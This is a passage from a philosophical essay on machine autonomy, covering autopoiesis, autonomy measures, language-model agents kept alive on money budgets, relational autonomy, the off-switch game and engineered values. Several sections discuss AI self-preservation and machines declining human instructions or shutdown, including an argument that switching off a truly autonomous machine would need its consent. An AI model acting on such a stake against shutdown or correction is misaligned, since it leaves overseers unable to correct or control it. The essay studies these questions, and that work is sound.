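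The two zeros look right, because the copy resembles Simon's ant, whose surroundings determine its path, and the coin resembles the random number generator that picks the garden robot's next bed. But the latch gets the maximum score even though it does nothing. It does have memory, and Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between memory and autonomy as the measure defines it. A light switch in a locked room would score the same. Neither repairs itself or is worse off in one position than in the other. The measure captures something autonomy plausibly requires, that a system's own state helps determine what it does next, but it does not measure whether this keeps the system in existence.

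The latch's score also depends on the coin toss. If an engineer always sets the latch to 1, its next state is never uncertain, so knowing its present state can't reduce any uncertainty, and the score is 0 even though the circuit is the same. The score depends on both the system and the range of states it might have been in, and a designer can narrow that range even though she doesn't appear in the formula.

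Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that their measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment, but less well when it can. Suppose the latch controls a lamp that counts as part of the environment. Anyone who can see the lamp then knows the bit, so the score drops to 0, although the latch still depends on nothing outside itself. When a system fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving the environment out and measuring only the mutual information between the system's consecutive states, which brings the latch's score back to 1.

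If the wiring is reversed, so that a lamp with a fixed setting controls the bit, an observer still sees a lamp and a bit that always agree and never change, but now the environment determines the bit's state. For such cases, Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of the measure, which requires knowing how the parts affect each other. Even this version leaves some cases unresolved. If a bit flips whenever the environment is 1, its next state depends on the bit and the environment together and can't be attributed to either alone.

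They tried the measure on simple automata, on an agent moving through space, on "gliders" (small patterns that move across the grid of a simulation called the Game of Life) and on a computer model of autopoiesis that Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974. They concluded, among other things, that they had taken the line between system and environment too much for granted. Someone has to draw that line before the formula can be applied, whereas in Varela's theory the system draws it by producing its own boundary.

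### The robot that charges its battery

An obvious objection to Haselager's energy-regulating robot is that it maintains itself only to serve its designer's purpose. The garden company made its robot return to the dock when the battery ran low because it can't water the garden with a flat battery. Charging therefore serves a goal the company chose, just as changing a company car's oil keeps the car running for the company's use.

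The garden robot does differ from organisms in the way the objection claims. Under Maturana and Varela's definition, all changes are subordinate to the maintenance of the system, while the robot's maintenance is subordinate to its work. One could test this by making maintenance and work conflict. If watering the last bed would permanently ruin the battery, the robot as the company built it might well water the bed if this earned enough points.

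But engineers could build a robot with the opposite priority, so that it watered plants only when this helped to keep it running. The critic would reply that the engineers had then chosen survival as its goal. Haselager can accept this, because his test concerns what depends on the goal now, not who put it there. The objection does show that keeping a battery charged is not enough, and that the purpose of the charging also matters.

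A harder problem is that a flat battery does the robot so little harm. It can sit in the shed all winter and start again when somebody plugs it in. Charging keeps the robot active, but its existence hardly depends on it. The ability to stop and start again cannot be decisive by itself, since some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores. But a bacterium made the spore, and when it revives it must resume producing itself or die, whereas the robot never produced itself. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) examines the stricter view that even robots with bodies cannot be agents, because agency arises from the biological autonomy of organisms.

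### Has software anything to lose?

Language models don't have even a battery to look after. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, assess them by a definition that Barandiaran and two colleagues published in 2009. It sets three conditions for being an agent:

- *Individuality*: the system produces, or at least sustains, itself as something distinct from its environment.
- *Normativity*: its standards of good and bad come from what it needs in order to remain viable.
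- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of what it does to its environment.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism produces it, the same metabolism makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals poisonous, and it moves itself. A nurse's care for a hospital patient doesn't meet the last condition, because the care is good for the patient but is the nurse's action.

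Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models do not meet the condition of individuality, because people and their tools keep a model in existence, and its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. The hardware works the same way whatever text it processes, and is unaffected by whether it processes any. Models also fail the normativity condition, because engineers choose the error score used in training and a bad answer does not put a model's existence at risk. They fail the asymmetry condition only in part. A model responds to a prompt, but each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and software that adds memory, planning and tools can make the model more of a source of what happens.

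Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it, and they take this as evidence that models have no norms of their own. This evidence is weaker than it used to be, because models that write out their reasoning before they answer sometimes correct themselves unasked. But the main argument doesn't depend on it, because a model's condition doesn't change when it fails to notice an error in a sum, whereas a bacterium that fails to notice a poison may die.

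*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that language models have no standards of success of their own and rely on external signals to evaluate what they produce. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) agrees that they lack autonomy in this sense. But theorists disagree about how strict the requirement should be. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts theorists who tie autonomy to metabolism, and so tend to deny that current machines have it, with those who hold "soft" accounts, which accept synthetic forms of self-maintenance.

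If software has nothing to lose, engineers could try to give it something. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) sets three conditions for an artificial speaker. The speaker must have a body whose state changes what it can perceive and do, it must use language in an activity that more than one participant regulates, and its continued existence must depend on how things go, which the paper calls "precariousness". The paper treats all three as things people can build into a system and inspect.

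### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the longest trial of this idea with language models. Six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned tasks. Each consisted of a language model with processes for memory, perception and planning, and each had a budget in place of a metabolism. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

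The agents also rewrote the files that described who they were and how to act, and these files went into the model each time an agent woke. This part of the design is most like Varela's network, because the agent's activity produces something that in turn produces that activity. It is only a small part, since the agents did not produce the models, the computers or the platform they ran on. Masumori and colleagues say they claim neither autopoiesis nor the kind of closure it requires.

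None of the agents managed to support itself. They started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars and did not earn enough to keep going before it ran out, so in May the researchers began paying a "basic income" of 15 dollars a day. The first outside earnings came on the 85th day, when a stranger paid five dollars for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled. Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' poor ability to sustain self-directed work, and websites that require phone numbers and proof of being human. They also observe that a language model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to survive.

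Some of the agents' behaviour did become more lifelike. At first they mostly answered messages, but later most of their messages were spontaneous. Spontaneous messages rose steeply after the researchers changed the agents' instructions, which had called each agent a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers deleted this and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new wording.

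The agents also became easier to tell apart by what they wrote when nobody had messaged them. That is individuality in the ordinary sense. Barandiaran and Almendros require a different kind, self-production, which two bacteria can each have even if they are impossible to tell apart.

The budget is the weakest point in the analogy. When the money ran out, the researchers changed the rule and the agents carried on, but nobody can do the same for a cell whose pumps have failed. Even if the researchers had let an agent "die", its files and the model would have survived, and somebody could have restarted it. A language model told that it will die when its money runs out may well try to save money, but this is not evidence of a stake in surviving, because the model has learned from the writings of people who fear death. On this account, the stake has to come from the system's organisation, and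 the researchers added the budget from outside.

### Interests without choices

If someone built a machine that produced and repaired itself, and that would be permanently lost if it stopped, it would have interests of its own, whatever its makers had hoped for. It might still be unable to choose among ends. A bacterium cannot consider whether sugar is worth swimming toward, and Haselager's robot cannot decide that something matters more than its energy level. Haselager leaves open whether full autonomy is attainable.

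People sometimes put other things ahead of survival. A prisoner on hunger strike, for example, damages her own body for a cause. If autonomy meant subordinating all changes to the maintenance of the body, she would be giving up her autonomy, but most people would see the strike as an unusually strong exercise of it.

Moreno and colleagues, who defend the account, deny that survival explains all the motives of creatures with complex behaviour. They mention proposals that the coordination of perception and movement may form a self-maintaining organisation of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros develop this idea by treating a person as a network of habits that persists because the person acts on them. They argue that norms arise from this identity as they do from a metabolism. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a paragraph right because of the kind of person he takes himself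 to be. In the same way, the prisoner may be maintaining an identity while harming her body.

This makes the account much more plausible for people, but habits can maintain themselves without anyone's approval. Each cigarette helps sustain a smoker's habit, even if she wishes she had never started. To distinguish her from the prisoner, the account must also require the power to examine and change one's habits, which self-maintenance alone doesn't provide.

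The move from metabolism to habits also makes it harder to exclude machines in principle. A robot whose routines grew stronger with use and faded without it would have a network of the right general kind, even if it never made any of its own parts. A language model whose parameters stay fixed while people use it lacks such a network, since nothing it writes strengthens or weakens its dispositions. A model that kept learning from its own activity would be a harder case.

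## Autonomy as an adaptive relation between machine and humans

On the relational account, autonomy is a relation between a machine and particular others in particular matters. The same machine can be autonomous from one person and dependent on another at the same time, and either relation can change while the machine stays the same. Metabolism and habits belong to a single system, so a biologist can study them without considering anyone else, but on this account such a study leaves out something essential to autonomy.

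### From whom, and in what

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, call autonomy "a relational and situated notion". In Castelfranchi's schema, an agent that needs a resource for a goal either depends on another agent or the environment for that resource, or is autonomous from it in that respect. "The robot is autonomous" is therefore incomplete without saying what the robot is autonomous from, and for which resource and goal.

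Suppose the garden robot has an owner, a manufacturer, and a supplier who sells filters for its pump. We can then finish the sentence in several ways.

| From whom | In what matter | The robot's position |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | When and where to water | Autonomous, because it learns this from the soil |
| The owner | Water | Dependent, because she can turn off the tap |
| The company | Today's round of the beds | Autonomous, because nobody there directs it |
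| The company | What counts as a good garden | Dependent, because only the company can retrain it |
| The supplier | Pump filters | Dependent, because nobody else sells them |

If a second shop starts stocking the filters, the robot no longer depends on the first, even though the robot itself has not changed. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it, by giving the agent new powers and resources. If the robots in a street took turns at the water main, each would lose some choice about when to water, but none would find the pipe dry because its neighbours had already used the water.

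The schema has no special place for a designer. The company appears in it just as the shop does, as somebody the robot may need something from.

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish self-sufficiency, which the solar-powered space probe had, from the freedom to make decisions while carrying out a task for somebody. They describe a client who delegates a task, consisting of an action and its intended result, to a contractor. In the narrowest case, the client specifies every step. In an open delegation, she specifies only the result, and the contractor must find a plan. The contractor has more autonomy from the client in the task if she specifies less of it, gives up more of the checking, or leaves more decisions to the contractor.

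Clients often have to delegate openly. The garden's owners, for example, are abroad and can't give exact instructions because they don't know how dry the south bed is. But a contractor with room to decide may do something other than what the client asked. Suppose one owner messages the robot to water the lawn. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call it *literal help* if the robot waters the lawn, and *overhelp* if it also waters the ferns. In *critical help*, the robot achieves the result another way, for instance by waiting for tonight's rain. In *hyper-critical help*, it neither does what the owner asked nor fully achieves the result, because it is protecting an interest she overlooked. For example, it might find a burst pipe under the lawn and shut off the water to save her cellar.

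Shutting off the water is the furthest of these from the owner's instruction, and the robot does it entirely for her sake. She might still object because she thinks the robot is wrong about the pipe or should not make such decisions. Falcone and Castelfranchi call disputes like this collaborative conflicts. They leave aside contractors with goals of their own, so a robot at the top of their scale has a great deal of operational autonomy but may have no full autonomy.

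### The role of the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades a system by the role it leaves to the user, who may be a person or another AI system. In order of increasing system autonomy, the five roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suppose a robot's owner wants the garden ready for a wedding. As an operator, she makes the plan and calls on the robot for help. As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work with the robot and can take over its part at any time. As a consultant, she leaves both to the robot, which stops to ask what she would prefer. She can send it comments and pause it, but she may be unable to take over the work. As an approver, she gives or withholds permission, and as an observer, she watches the robot work.

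The same machine could work at any of these levels. The paper illustrates this with an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI, keeping its language model, tools and surroundings the same while the user's role changes. Even a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision, whereas a very capable agent has little if it must consult somebody before every step.

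Because the paper treats autonomy as a design decision, it defines autonomy by how developers *design* the agent to operate, which can differ from how the agent actually operates. Suppose the company designed the robot to consult its owner, but she has lost her phone and a programming error makes the robot take silence for consent. The robot's level of autonomy has not changed by the paper's definition, but on Castelfranchi's schema it has become autonomous from her in everything it used to ask about. The paper's definition suits its proposal that an independent body issue certificates describing how much autonomy an agent has, since a certificate is a good way to hold a company to what it designed. Castelfranchi's schema is more useful to a guest near the robot, who will care more about what it is going to do.

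### Against autonomy as being left alone

Both schemes largely measure how far people leave a machine alone. Moffat (2023), in *Relational Approaches to Autonomous Systems Ethics*, calls this the negative model of autonomy and objects that it leaves out what the machine does with its freedom. He also thinks no machine fits the model, because a system only appears to be free from interference when people constantly monitor, modify and update many other systems. Moffat draws on feminist philosophers who argue that a person recognises herself as a self only by recognising her relations to others, including her need for them.

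This can be read as two different claims. The first is that others help to make and keep a being autonomous. A woman may have learned to argue from her teachers, but she can still argue after they have died. The second is that autonomy partly *consists* in how others relate to a being now, as a tenant's freedom to paint the kitchen consists partly in what the landlord allows. Moffat's point about maintenance supports the first claim but does not establish the second, since a machine could need many people to keep it running and still decide certain matters without them.

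*Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* (Pianca and Santucci, 2022) has the same gap. Pianca and Santucci argue that a robot working among people must learn from them how to behave in a home or a hospital before anyone can safely supervise it less. Programmers could not write out all the rules in advance, because many rules differ between cultures and people notice some only when somebody breaks them. A robot with a complete list would also be automatic rather than autonomous. Pianca and Santucci would therefore build in a few prohibitions, such as one on harming sentient beings, and have the robot learn the rest from the people around it. This is sensible advice about training, but they also say that people *grant* a robot its autonomy, in different degrees for different situations, that people keep control, and that the robot chooses only the means. The dependence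 is mutual, since people rely on the robot's flexibility, but only people can change its terms.

Gransche makes the stronger claim that an individual alone cannot be autonomous in the political sense, because setting rules requires recognition by others. Suppose the robot runs a string round its moss and announces that nobody may walk there. If guests stay off because the string is in the way, the robot has only put up an obstacle. If they stay off because the owner asked them to, the owner has made the rule. The robot has made a rule for them only if they recognize its authority to make one.

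That seems right about rules for other people, but it is less clear that a being needs recognition to give itself a rule. A castaway can resolve not to work on Sundays, and keep or break that resolution, with nobody there to acknowledge it.

Recognition is also a poor guide to what a machine can do. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, quotes research suggesting that people picture autonomous robots as more human than other systems, partly because movement strongly affects perception. The company might therefore get people to respect the moss more by fitting the robot with eyelids. If recognition were enough for autonomy, the eyelids would make the robot autonomous. If recognition counts only when the machine deserves it, the machine must have something that makes it deserving. Gransche says that no robot could judge a rule valid for all robots, itself included, and still decide not to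 follow it just now. This suggests that the deserving feature might be the ability to do so, which a robot could have whether or not anybody noticed.

### A robot that asks first

A machine can adapt to people without recognition or rules. In the off-switch game, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot consults a human because it is uncertain about what she wants. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or present its plan to her and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to do what she considers best, but only she knows how much the act is worth to her.

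Suppose the garden robot is considering whether to cut the old rose by the gate down to the ground. There is a 0.6 probability that cutting it would please the owner, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that her late father planted it, in which case cutting it is worth −20. If the robot is switched off, it leaves the rose alone, which is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
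| Cut the rose now | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Asking does best because the owner will stop the robot in exactly the cases where cutting would do harm. In general, if U is the unknown value of the act, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even if nobody forbids it to tamper with the switch.

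The result depends on how much the robot knows and how far it can trust her judgement. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the rose cut, asking is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off if she is wrong less than 43 per cent of the time. If the robot has watched her for a year and is 95 per cent sure that she would like the rose cut, cutting at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. It should then cut without asking if she is wrong more than about one time in ten. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by asking.

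The robot adapts to its user by asking her less as it comes to know her better, and it asks without being ordered to. But its calculation measures everything by what she values. It stops asking only because it has become more confident about what she would say. This moves it up the scale, from a user who is consulted towards one who only observes, but gives it no say over what is worth doing. By Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, the robot has *adopted* her goals, which means it has them because they are hers and only as long as they are.

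Deferring is not servile in itself. An architect with strong views about tiles may let the client choose them, because it is the client's bathroom, but would quit if the client wanted to brick up the fire escape. The robot in the game could refuse a request like that only if it thought its owner would really prefer a refusal. It therefore does not govern itself, although it serves her better than a robot that never asks. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach a similar conclusion about current AI systems in general. They find these systems highly sophisticated but confined to preset objectives and lacking the critical self-reflection that full autonomy needs, though they do not rule out full autonomy for future systems.

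*Designing machines with autonomy* describes three design concepts, including Poet on the Shore, for machines that would exist and evolve alongside people, neither serving nor commanding them. Such a machine might adapt to people as a fox adapts to a town. That would free it from servility, but it would not show that the machine could choose its own goals.

### Would an autonomous machine respect people?

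Hooker and Kim think a machine that truly governed itself would respect people's autonomy without anyone making it want to serve them. They base this on their view that an action needs coherent reasons behind it, which they apply to machines.

1. If a machine takes certain reasons to justify an act, it must accept that they justify the same act for anyone to whom they apply.
2. Suppose it interferes with a person's plan for certain reasons.
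3. That person could, at least conceivably, have the same reasons for interfering with the machine's plan.
4. So the machine endorses interference with its own plan, and thereby decides not to do what it has decided to do.
5. Reasons that contradict themselves in this way cannot explain behaviour, so the interference is not an autonomous action.

Hooker and Kim treat plans as conditional, which makes the principle less restrictive than it sounds. A woman who steps into the road to catch a bus plans to cross if no car is coming, so a robot that drags her out of the way of a car she hasn't seen does not interfere with her plan. They also allow force that prevents only unethical behaviour. The robot may grab her arm if she tries to steal a phone, but it may not lock her in a closet to stop her cheating on her taxes, because that would prevent ethical behaviour too.

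Conditional plans are also a problem for step 4. Suppose two bakers on the same street each get up at four to win the other's customers. Each can accept that her rival has the same reason to compete with her without deciding against her own plan, because that plan is to sell out by nine *unless the other baker wins the customers first*. A domineering machine could likewise plan to take over the street's water supply unless someone stronger prevented it, and accept that others might try the same thing. Perhaps no reasonable agent would agree to live on such terms, but that is a further claim about what is reasonable, and it does not follow from coherence.

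If the argument did succeed, it would bind people as well. An owner who switched off a truly autonomous machine halfway through a harmless plan would be interfering with another agent. She would need its informed consent, so the two would have to agree on the use of the off switch. These obligations would not depend on who built the machine, because Hooker and Kim derive their principles from the formal properties of agency.

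### Riegler's paradox

Riegler expects growing autonomy to end the relationship in which people tell machines what to do. He distinguishes a machine that finds its own way to a goal people have set from one whose goals and rules emerge from its own workings. Engineers judge a machine by its *output*, such as whether a robotic mower has cut the grass. An animal, he argues, controls its *input*, for example by drinking until it no longer feels thirsty. For a machine organised like an animal, an order would be one more disturbance to deal with. Riegler quotes the biologist Humberto Maturana, who wrote that instructions given to such systems "will only trigger changes in them; they will not specify what happens to them".

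People also could not easily work out how such a machine operates by watching it. Riegler imagines a box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four possible outputs. Each of the sixteen combinations of input and internal state could lead to any of the four outputs, which gives 4¹⁶, or about four billion, ways to wire the box. People cope with such complexity by treating complicated things as simple, or by imagining that those things are human. The paradox is therefore that people want more autonomous robots because homes and streets are unpredictable, but a robot with enough autonomy would no longer do the jobs they wanted it for. Ekbia (2015), in *Heteronomous humans and autonomous agents*, finds a related tension in a tradition of AI that seeks systems complex enough to start actions on their own but simple enough for people to understand and control.

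The argument from Maturana proves too much, because humans are living systems too. A speaker's words don't specify what happens in a listener's brain, yet people can ask for the salt and get it. This works because a listener can adopt a speaker's goal while keeping her own. The real danger is that a machine might have no reason to adopt anyone else's goals.

Riegler compares working with autonomous machines to domesticating animals. People have tamed and bred some highly autonomous animals, which suggests that autonomy and instruction can go together. But he cites a count in which only 14 of 148 mammal species proved suitable. Zebras are too bad-tempered, deer panic, and Riegler doesn't consider even cats domesticated, because they don't obey. He fears that machines, which share no ancestry with people, may meet none of the conditions for domestication. Unlike zebras, however, language models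 have since learned from human writing to follow requests in ordinary words. This weakens his reason for expecting that machines with goals of their own would be too alien to talk to, though it doesn't refute him, because people still set the goals those models work towards.

Riegler, like Hooker and Kim, thinks an instruction to a fully autonomous machine would become a request that the machine could turn down. Hooker and Kim think the machine would refuse only for coherent reasons that respected people's plans, while Riegler thinks the machine and humans might not converse at all.

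### Who set the terms, and who can change them

The company chose the terms of the garden robot's relation to its owner. It decided that the robot would consult her and not the neighbour, and what would count as her approval. This seems to bring the designer back into the account, but how a relation began doesn't settle how the parties relate to each other now. Whether a marriage was arranged or freely chosen, for example, doesn't determine whether the couple are equals.

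On the relational account, the robot's autonomy from the company depends on the company's present power over it, rather than on the designer's past intentions, as in the independence account. If the company can rewrite the robot overnight, the robot depends on it even if it never does so, just as a servant who may do as she pleases still depends on a master who could change his mind. If the company goes bankrupt and nobody inherits the passwords, the robot becomes more autonomous from its maker, although the intentions behind its design are the same. It still lacks full autonomy because it cannot revise its final goal.

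In her work with the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio, Johnson repeats her warning about hidden design decisions and calls the problem "sociotechnical blindness". They distinguish a computational artefact, such as the program and body of a drone, from the AI system it belongs to, which includes human behaviour and institutions. A drone may select a target by itself, but people decide to launch it, and its strike is an act of war only because governments treat it as one. They also discuss a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and knocks over a child. Some writers hold nobody responsible in this case, but Johnson and Verdicchio argue that whoever gave the dog a reason to save power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

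They are right that the designers had a choice there. They are less convincing when they argue that designers control a machine because its program and body limit its behaviour. A piano's maker gives it 88 keys but doesn't decide what tune is played. For an agent that can browse the web and write and run its own code, like the example in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the limits still allow most of what anyone can do with a computer.

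Castelfranchi's schema offers a less drastic response to the warning than dropping the word "autonomy" for machines, because nobody can complete the schema without naming people. For example, we can say that the robot is autonomous from its owner about watering, but dependent on the company about what counts as a good garden. This wording is clumsy, but it makes the company's role clear. It also leaves open whether the robot could ever hold the company's idea of a good garden as its own.

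## Whether engineered values can be a machine's own

Suppose the garden robot could compare the company's idea of a good garden with other ideas, and on reflection still preferred the company's. A critic might say the idea was never really the robot's, because engineers had put it there. No improvement in the robot's abilities would answer this objection, because it is about the robot's past. Some philosophers think the past can settle whether a value is someone's own. Much of their evidence comes from stories about people whose values somebody else has changed.

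### Ann and Beth

Hakli and Mäkelä apply the best-known of these stories, Mele's, to machines in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has thought for years about how to live and has concluded that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work as Ann does. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as much as Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

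Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, autonomy takes more than approving of one's own desires on reflection, since both women would do that. He therefore adds a historical condition for autonomy.

The condition depends on whether a pro-attitude is unsheddable, meaning that a person's psychological make-up keeps her from voluntarily doing anything that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. An unsheddable pro-attitude is also *compelled* if she acquired it without using her own capacities for control over her mental life. According to Mele, she holds a value authentically only if it is not compelled or she arranged the compulsion herself. Beth did not arrange hers, unlike a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for tobacco.

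Mele extends the condition to values an agent has from the start. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values. The devil does not override the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent has none yet, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. He says the same about values that somebody engineers into an agent after it comes into existence but before it has any such control.

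### A robot with every ability

Critics who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something that robots lack, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. Roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by granting the robot everything. Their robot is conscious, has emotions, and can reflect on its values and adopt the ones that it thinks reasons best support. They argue that it may still lack autonomy:

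1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
2. An agent does not hold a pro-attitude autonomously if the pro-attitude is compelled and the agent did not arrange this.
3. Every robot needs some pro-attitude that its makers program in, such as a reward function to maximise. Without one, it would have no motive to do anything, including learn.
4. The robot cannot shed this pro-attitude.
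5. So the pro-attitude is compelled, and the robot does not hold it autonomously.
6. The pro-attitude guides what the robot learns, and therefore what it later does.
7. This undermines the robot's responsibility for actions that are rooted in the pro-attitude.

Given step 6, the fact that a learning robot may surprise its designers does not help show that its values are its own. Nobody foresaw that the garden robot would water the ferns every third day, but it learned to do so because its goal was green leaves.

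Hakli and Mäkelä came to this argument by comparing robots with groups. Mäkelä had argued earlier that it would be unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members create it for their own purpose. That purpose becomes the core of the group's values and the standpoint from which it reflects. But a group can act only through its members, whereas a robot at some point starts to act without its engineers. The argument about robots therefore has to rely on the built-in objective where the argument about groups relies on the members' continuing control.

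To show what robots lack, they describe the son of a domineering soldier who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of bloodshed, he begins to doubt the army's aims and his own, goes through a long crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could even imagine a similar story about a robot, such as one that got bored with factory work and now does mathematics.

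Step 3 is plausible, although a reward function may not be a pro-attitude of the robot's, since what a trained robot ends up wanting can differ from what its training rewarded. But step 4 does not follow from step 3. A stone arch needs a wooden frame only until the keystone is in. Similarly, a robot might need a built-in objective to begin learning, then acquire other values and become able to drop the original objective. Totschnig thinks a machine could change its final goal. Hakli and Mäkelä say only that such objectives "seem to be practically unsheddable". That is fair about most existing machines, but it fits badly with the robot they imagine. If that robot really can adopt whichever values reasons best support, it should be able to give up its original objective when reasons count against it.

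### People start somewhere too

An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people in much the same way. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of outside shaping matters, not the mere fact of it. They think programming a robot is closer to brainwashing Beth than to the way people ordinarily acquire their characters.

This reply requires an account of bad shaping that applies to the robot but not to a child. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that, on Mele's account, the source of compulsion doesn't have to be an agent. Some ordinary human desires then seem to be compelled too. A baby wants warmth and company before she has any control over her own mind, and she will probably never be able to stop wanting them. These desires are compelled if evolution can compel desires. Saying that only agents can compel desires would avoid this result, but then the argument would not apply to the robot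 that lightning made in the scrapyard, even though it is identical to the company's robot.

The best way to resolve this difficulty is to say that an agent is less autonomous the more of its conduct depends on values it cannot give up. A woman who can't help wanting company can still give up her career or her religion, as the mercenary gave up war, whereas the garden robot's objective guides everything it learns. This version of the argument is persuasive, but it applies equally to the robot from the scrapyard.

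Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, starts from the same fact about people but reaches a more favorable conclusion about machines. If people ever act freely, there must be a first time. They had no control over the character they act from on that occasion, because controlling it would have required an earlier free act. So a free act can come from a character the agent did not choose.

Cyr uses this argument to defend Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will, which considers only how a person's desires are arranged when she acts. Roughly, she acts freely if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, and she could have made a different desire effective instead. Cyr tests the theory on science fiction. In a story by Greg Egan, a man called Mark has brain damage that prevents him from enjoying anything. Doctors give him an artificial network based on the brain records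 of four thousand dead men, and software that lets him adjust how much he enjoys each thing. He uses it to make himself love a woman, and later worries that the choice was not his. Isaac Asimov's robot Andrew goes to court to ask for his freedom. The court can decide only his legal status, but Cyr thinks Andrew's desires are arranged in a way that would satisfy Frankfurt's theory. He concludes that an artificial mind that met the theory's conditions would be no less free because somebody had made it.

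Cyr applies this even to a sweet-natured woman who wakes up with a killer's values because psychologists implanted them overnight. He thinks she is less free than most adults but still somewhat free, much as a novice tennis player has some control over where her serve goes. This is harder to accept. The argument about first free acts shows that an unchosen character doesn't always rule out freedom, but a child who starts with an unchosen character has lost nothing, whereas the psychologists destroyed a character the woman had spent years improving.

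### Changes that nobody intended

It is natural to blame the psychologists for what the woman does next. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* compares a similar victim, Sally, with Natalie, whom nobody manipulated. Natalie was just as gentle as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passed over her house and changed her values while she slept. Both women then deliberate calmly and kill a neighbour. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Natalie too.

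The philosopher Xiaofei Liu thinks a manipulator does make the difference. De Marco's *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (2022) discusses Liu's example of a man called Plum, who grows up among radio signals sent at random by a machine that no agent designed or controls. The signals shape Plum's character and values, but he happens to end up thinking like an ordinary person. Under their influence he plans and commits a murder. Liu holds Plum responsible because he sees no relevant difference between these signals and the other causes that make people what they are.

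De Marco replies that the verdict depends on details that Liu leaves open. If Plum's values ruled out even wanting to kill, until the signals suddenly overturned them and left him with nothing to weigh against the new ones, then he is in Natalie's position and is not responsible. If the signals merely led him to see his situation in a certain way, as a friend's provoking remark might, then he is responsible, and he would be equally responsible if somebody had sent the signals on purpose. Mele describes Carl, a dieter whom somebody secretly shows subliminal messages that make him want a snack about once a day. Carl can always resist, and gives in about one time in twenty. It seems implausible that his responsibility for those snacks depends on whether the urges came from the messages or arose normally.

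In both versions of Plum's case, the verdict depends on how large the change was and whether Plum could do anything about it. The same seems true of machines. Suppose the garden robot had compared many gardens, come to prefer roses, and could have explained why. One night a change to its memory replaces this preference with an unshakeable love of gravel. The robot loses the same control over its values whether the company sent the change or lightning caused it, although the company would have done wrong by sending it.

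### When there was no earlier self

Most engineered values differ from the love of gravel because they don't replace values the machine had already worked out for itself. When the company first trained the garden robot to seek green leaf, the robot had no views about gardens for the training to override.

This weakens the comparison with Beth. Her case is disturbing partly because the dean destroyed values she had spent years refining. Suppose he had instead created a new philosopher with Ann's values from her first moment. Many people would find that alarming, but nobody could complain that the new philosopher had lost her former way of life. De Marco and Cyr point out that views based on bypassing an agent's control cannot distinguish an agent designed before birth from an ordinary person, because nobody bypasses the designed agent's capacities once they have developed.

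Mele's condition covers the new philosopher because it counts innate values as compelled if she can't shed them. The objection to her autonomy is then that she can't shed her values. Testing whether being designed is also an objection requires a case in which a designer has planned the agent's whole life, but nobody bypasses anything and no unsheddable value influences the act.

### Diana and Ernie

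Mele describes such a case. It assumes determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Diana is a goddess who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, and she works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about, so she assembles that zygote atom by atom. The man, Ernie, is sane and well informed and has excellent self-control. At thirty he deliberates rationally, judges that the act is best and performs it, and no unsheddable value moves him to do so. In a later version, Diana plans all his other actions too.

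Mele uses Ernie in an argument about free will:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. The unusual origin of Ernie's zygote makes no significant difference to this. In a deterministic universe, someone who grows from an ordinary zygote is no freer and no more responsible than he is.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

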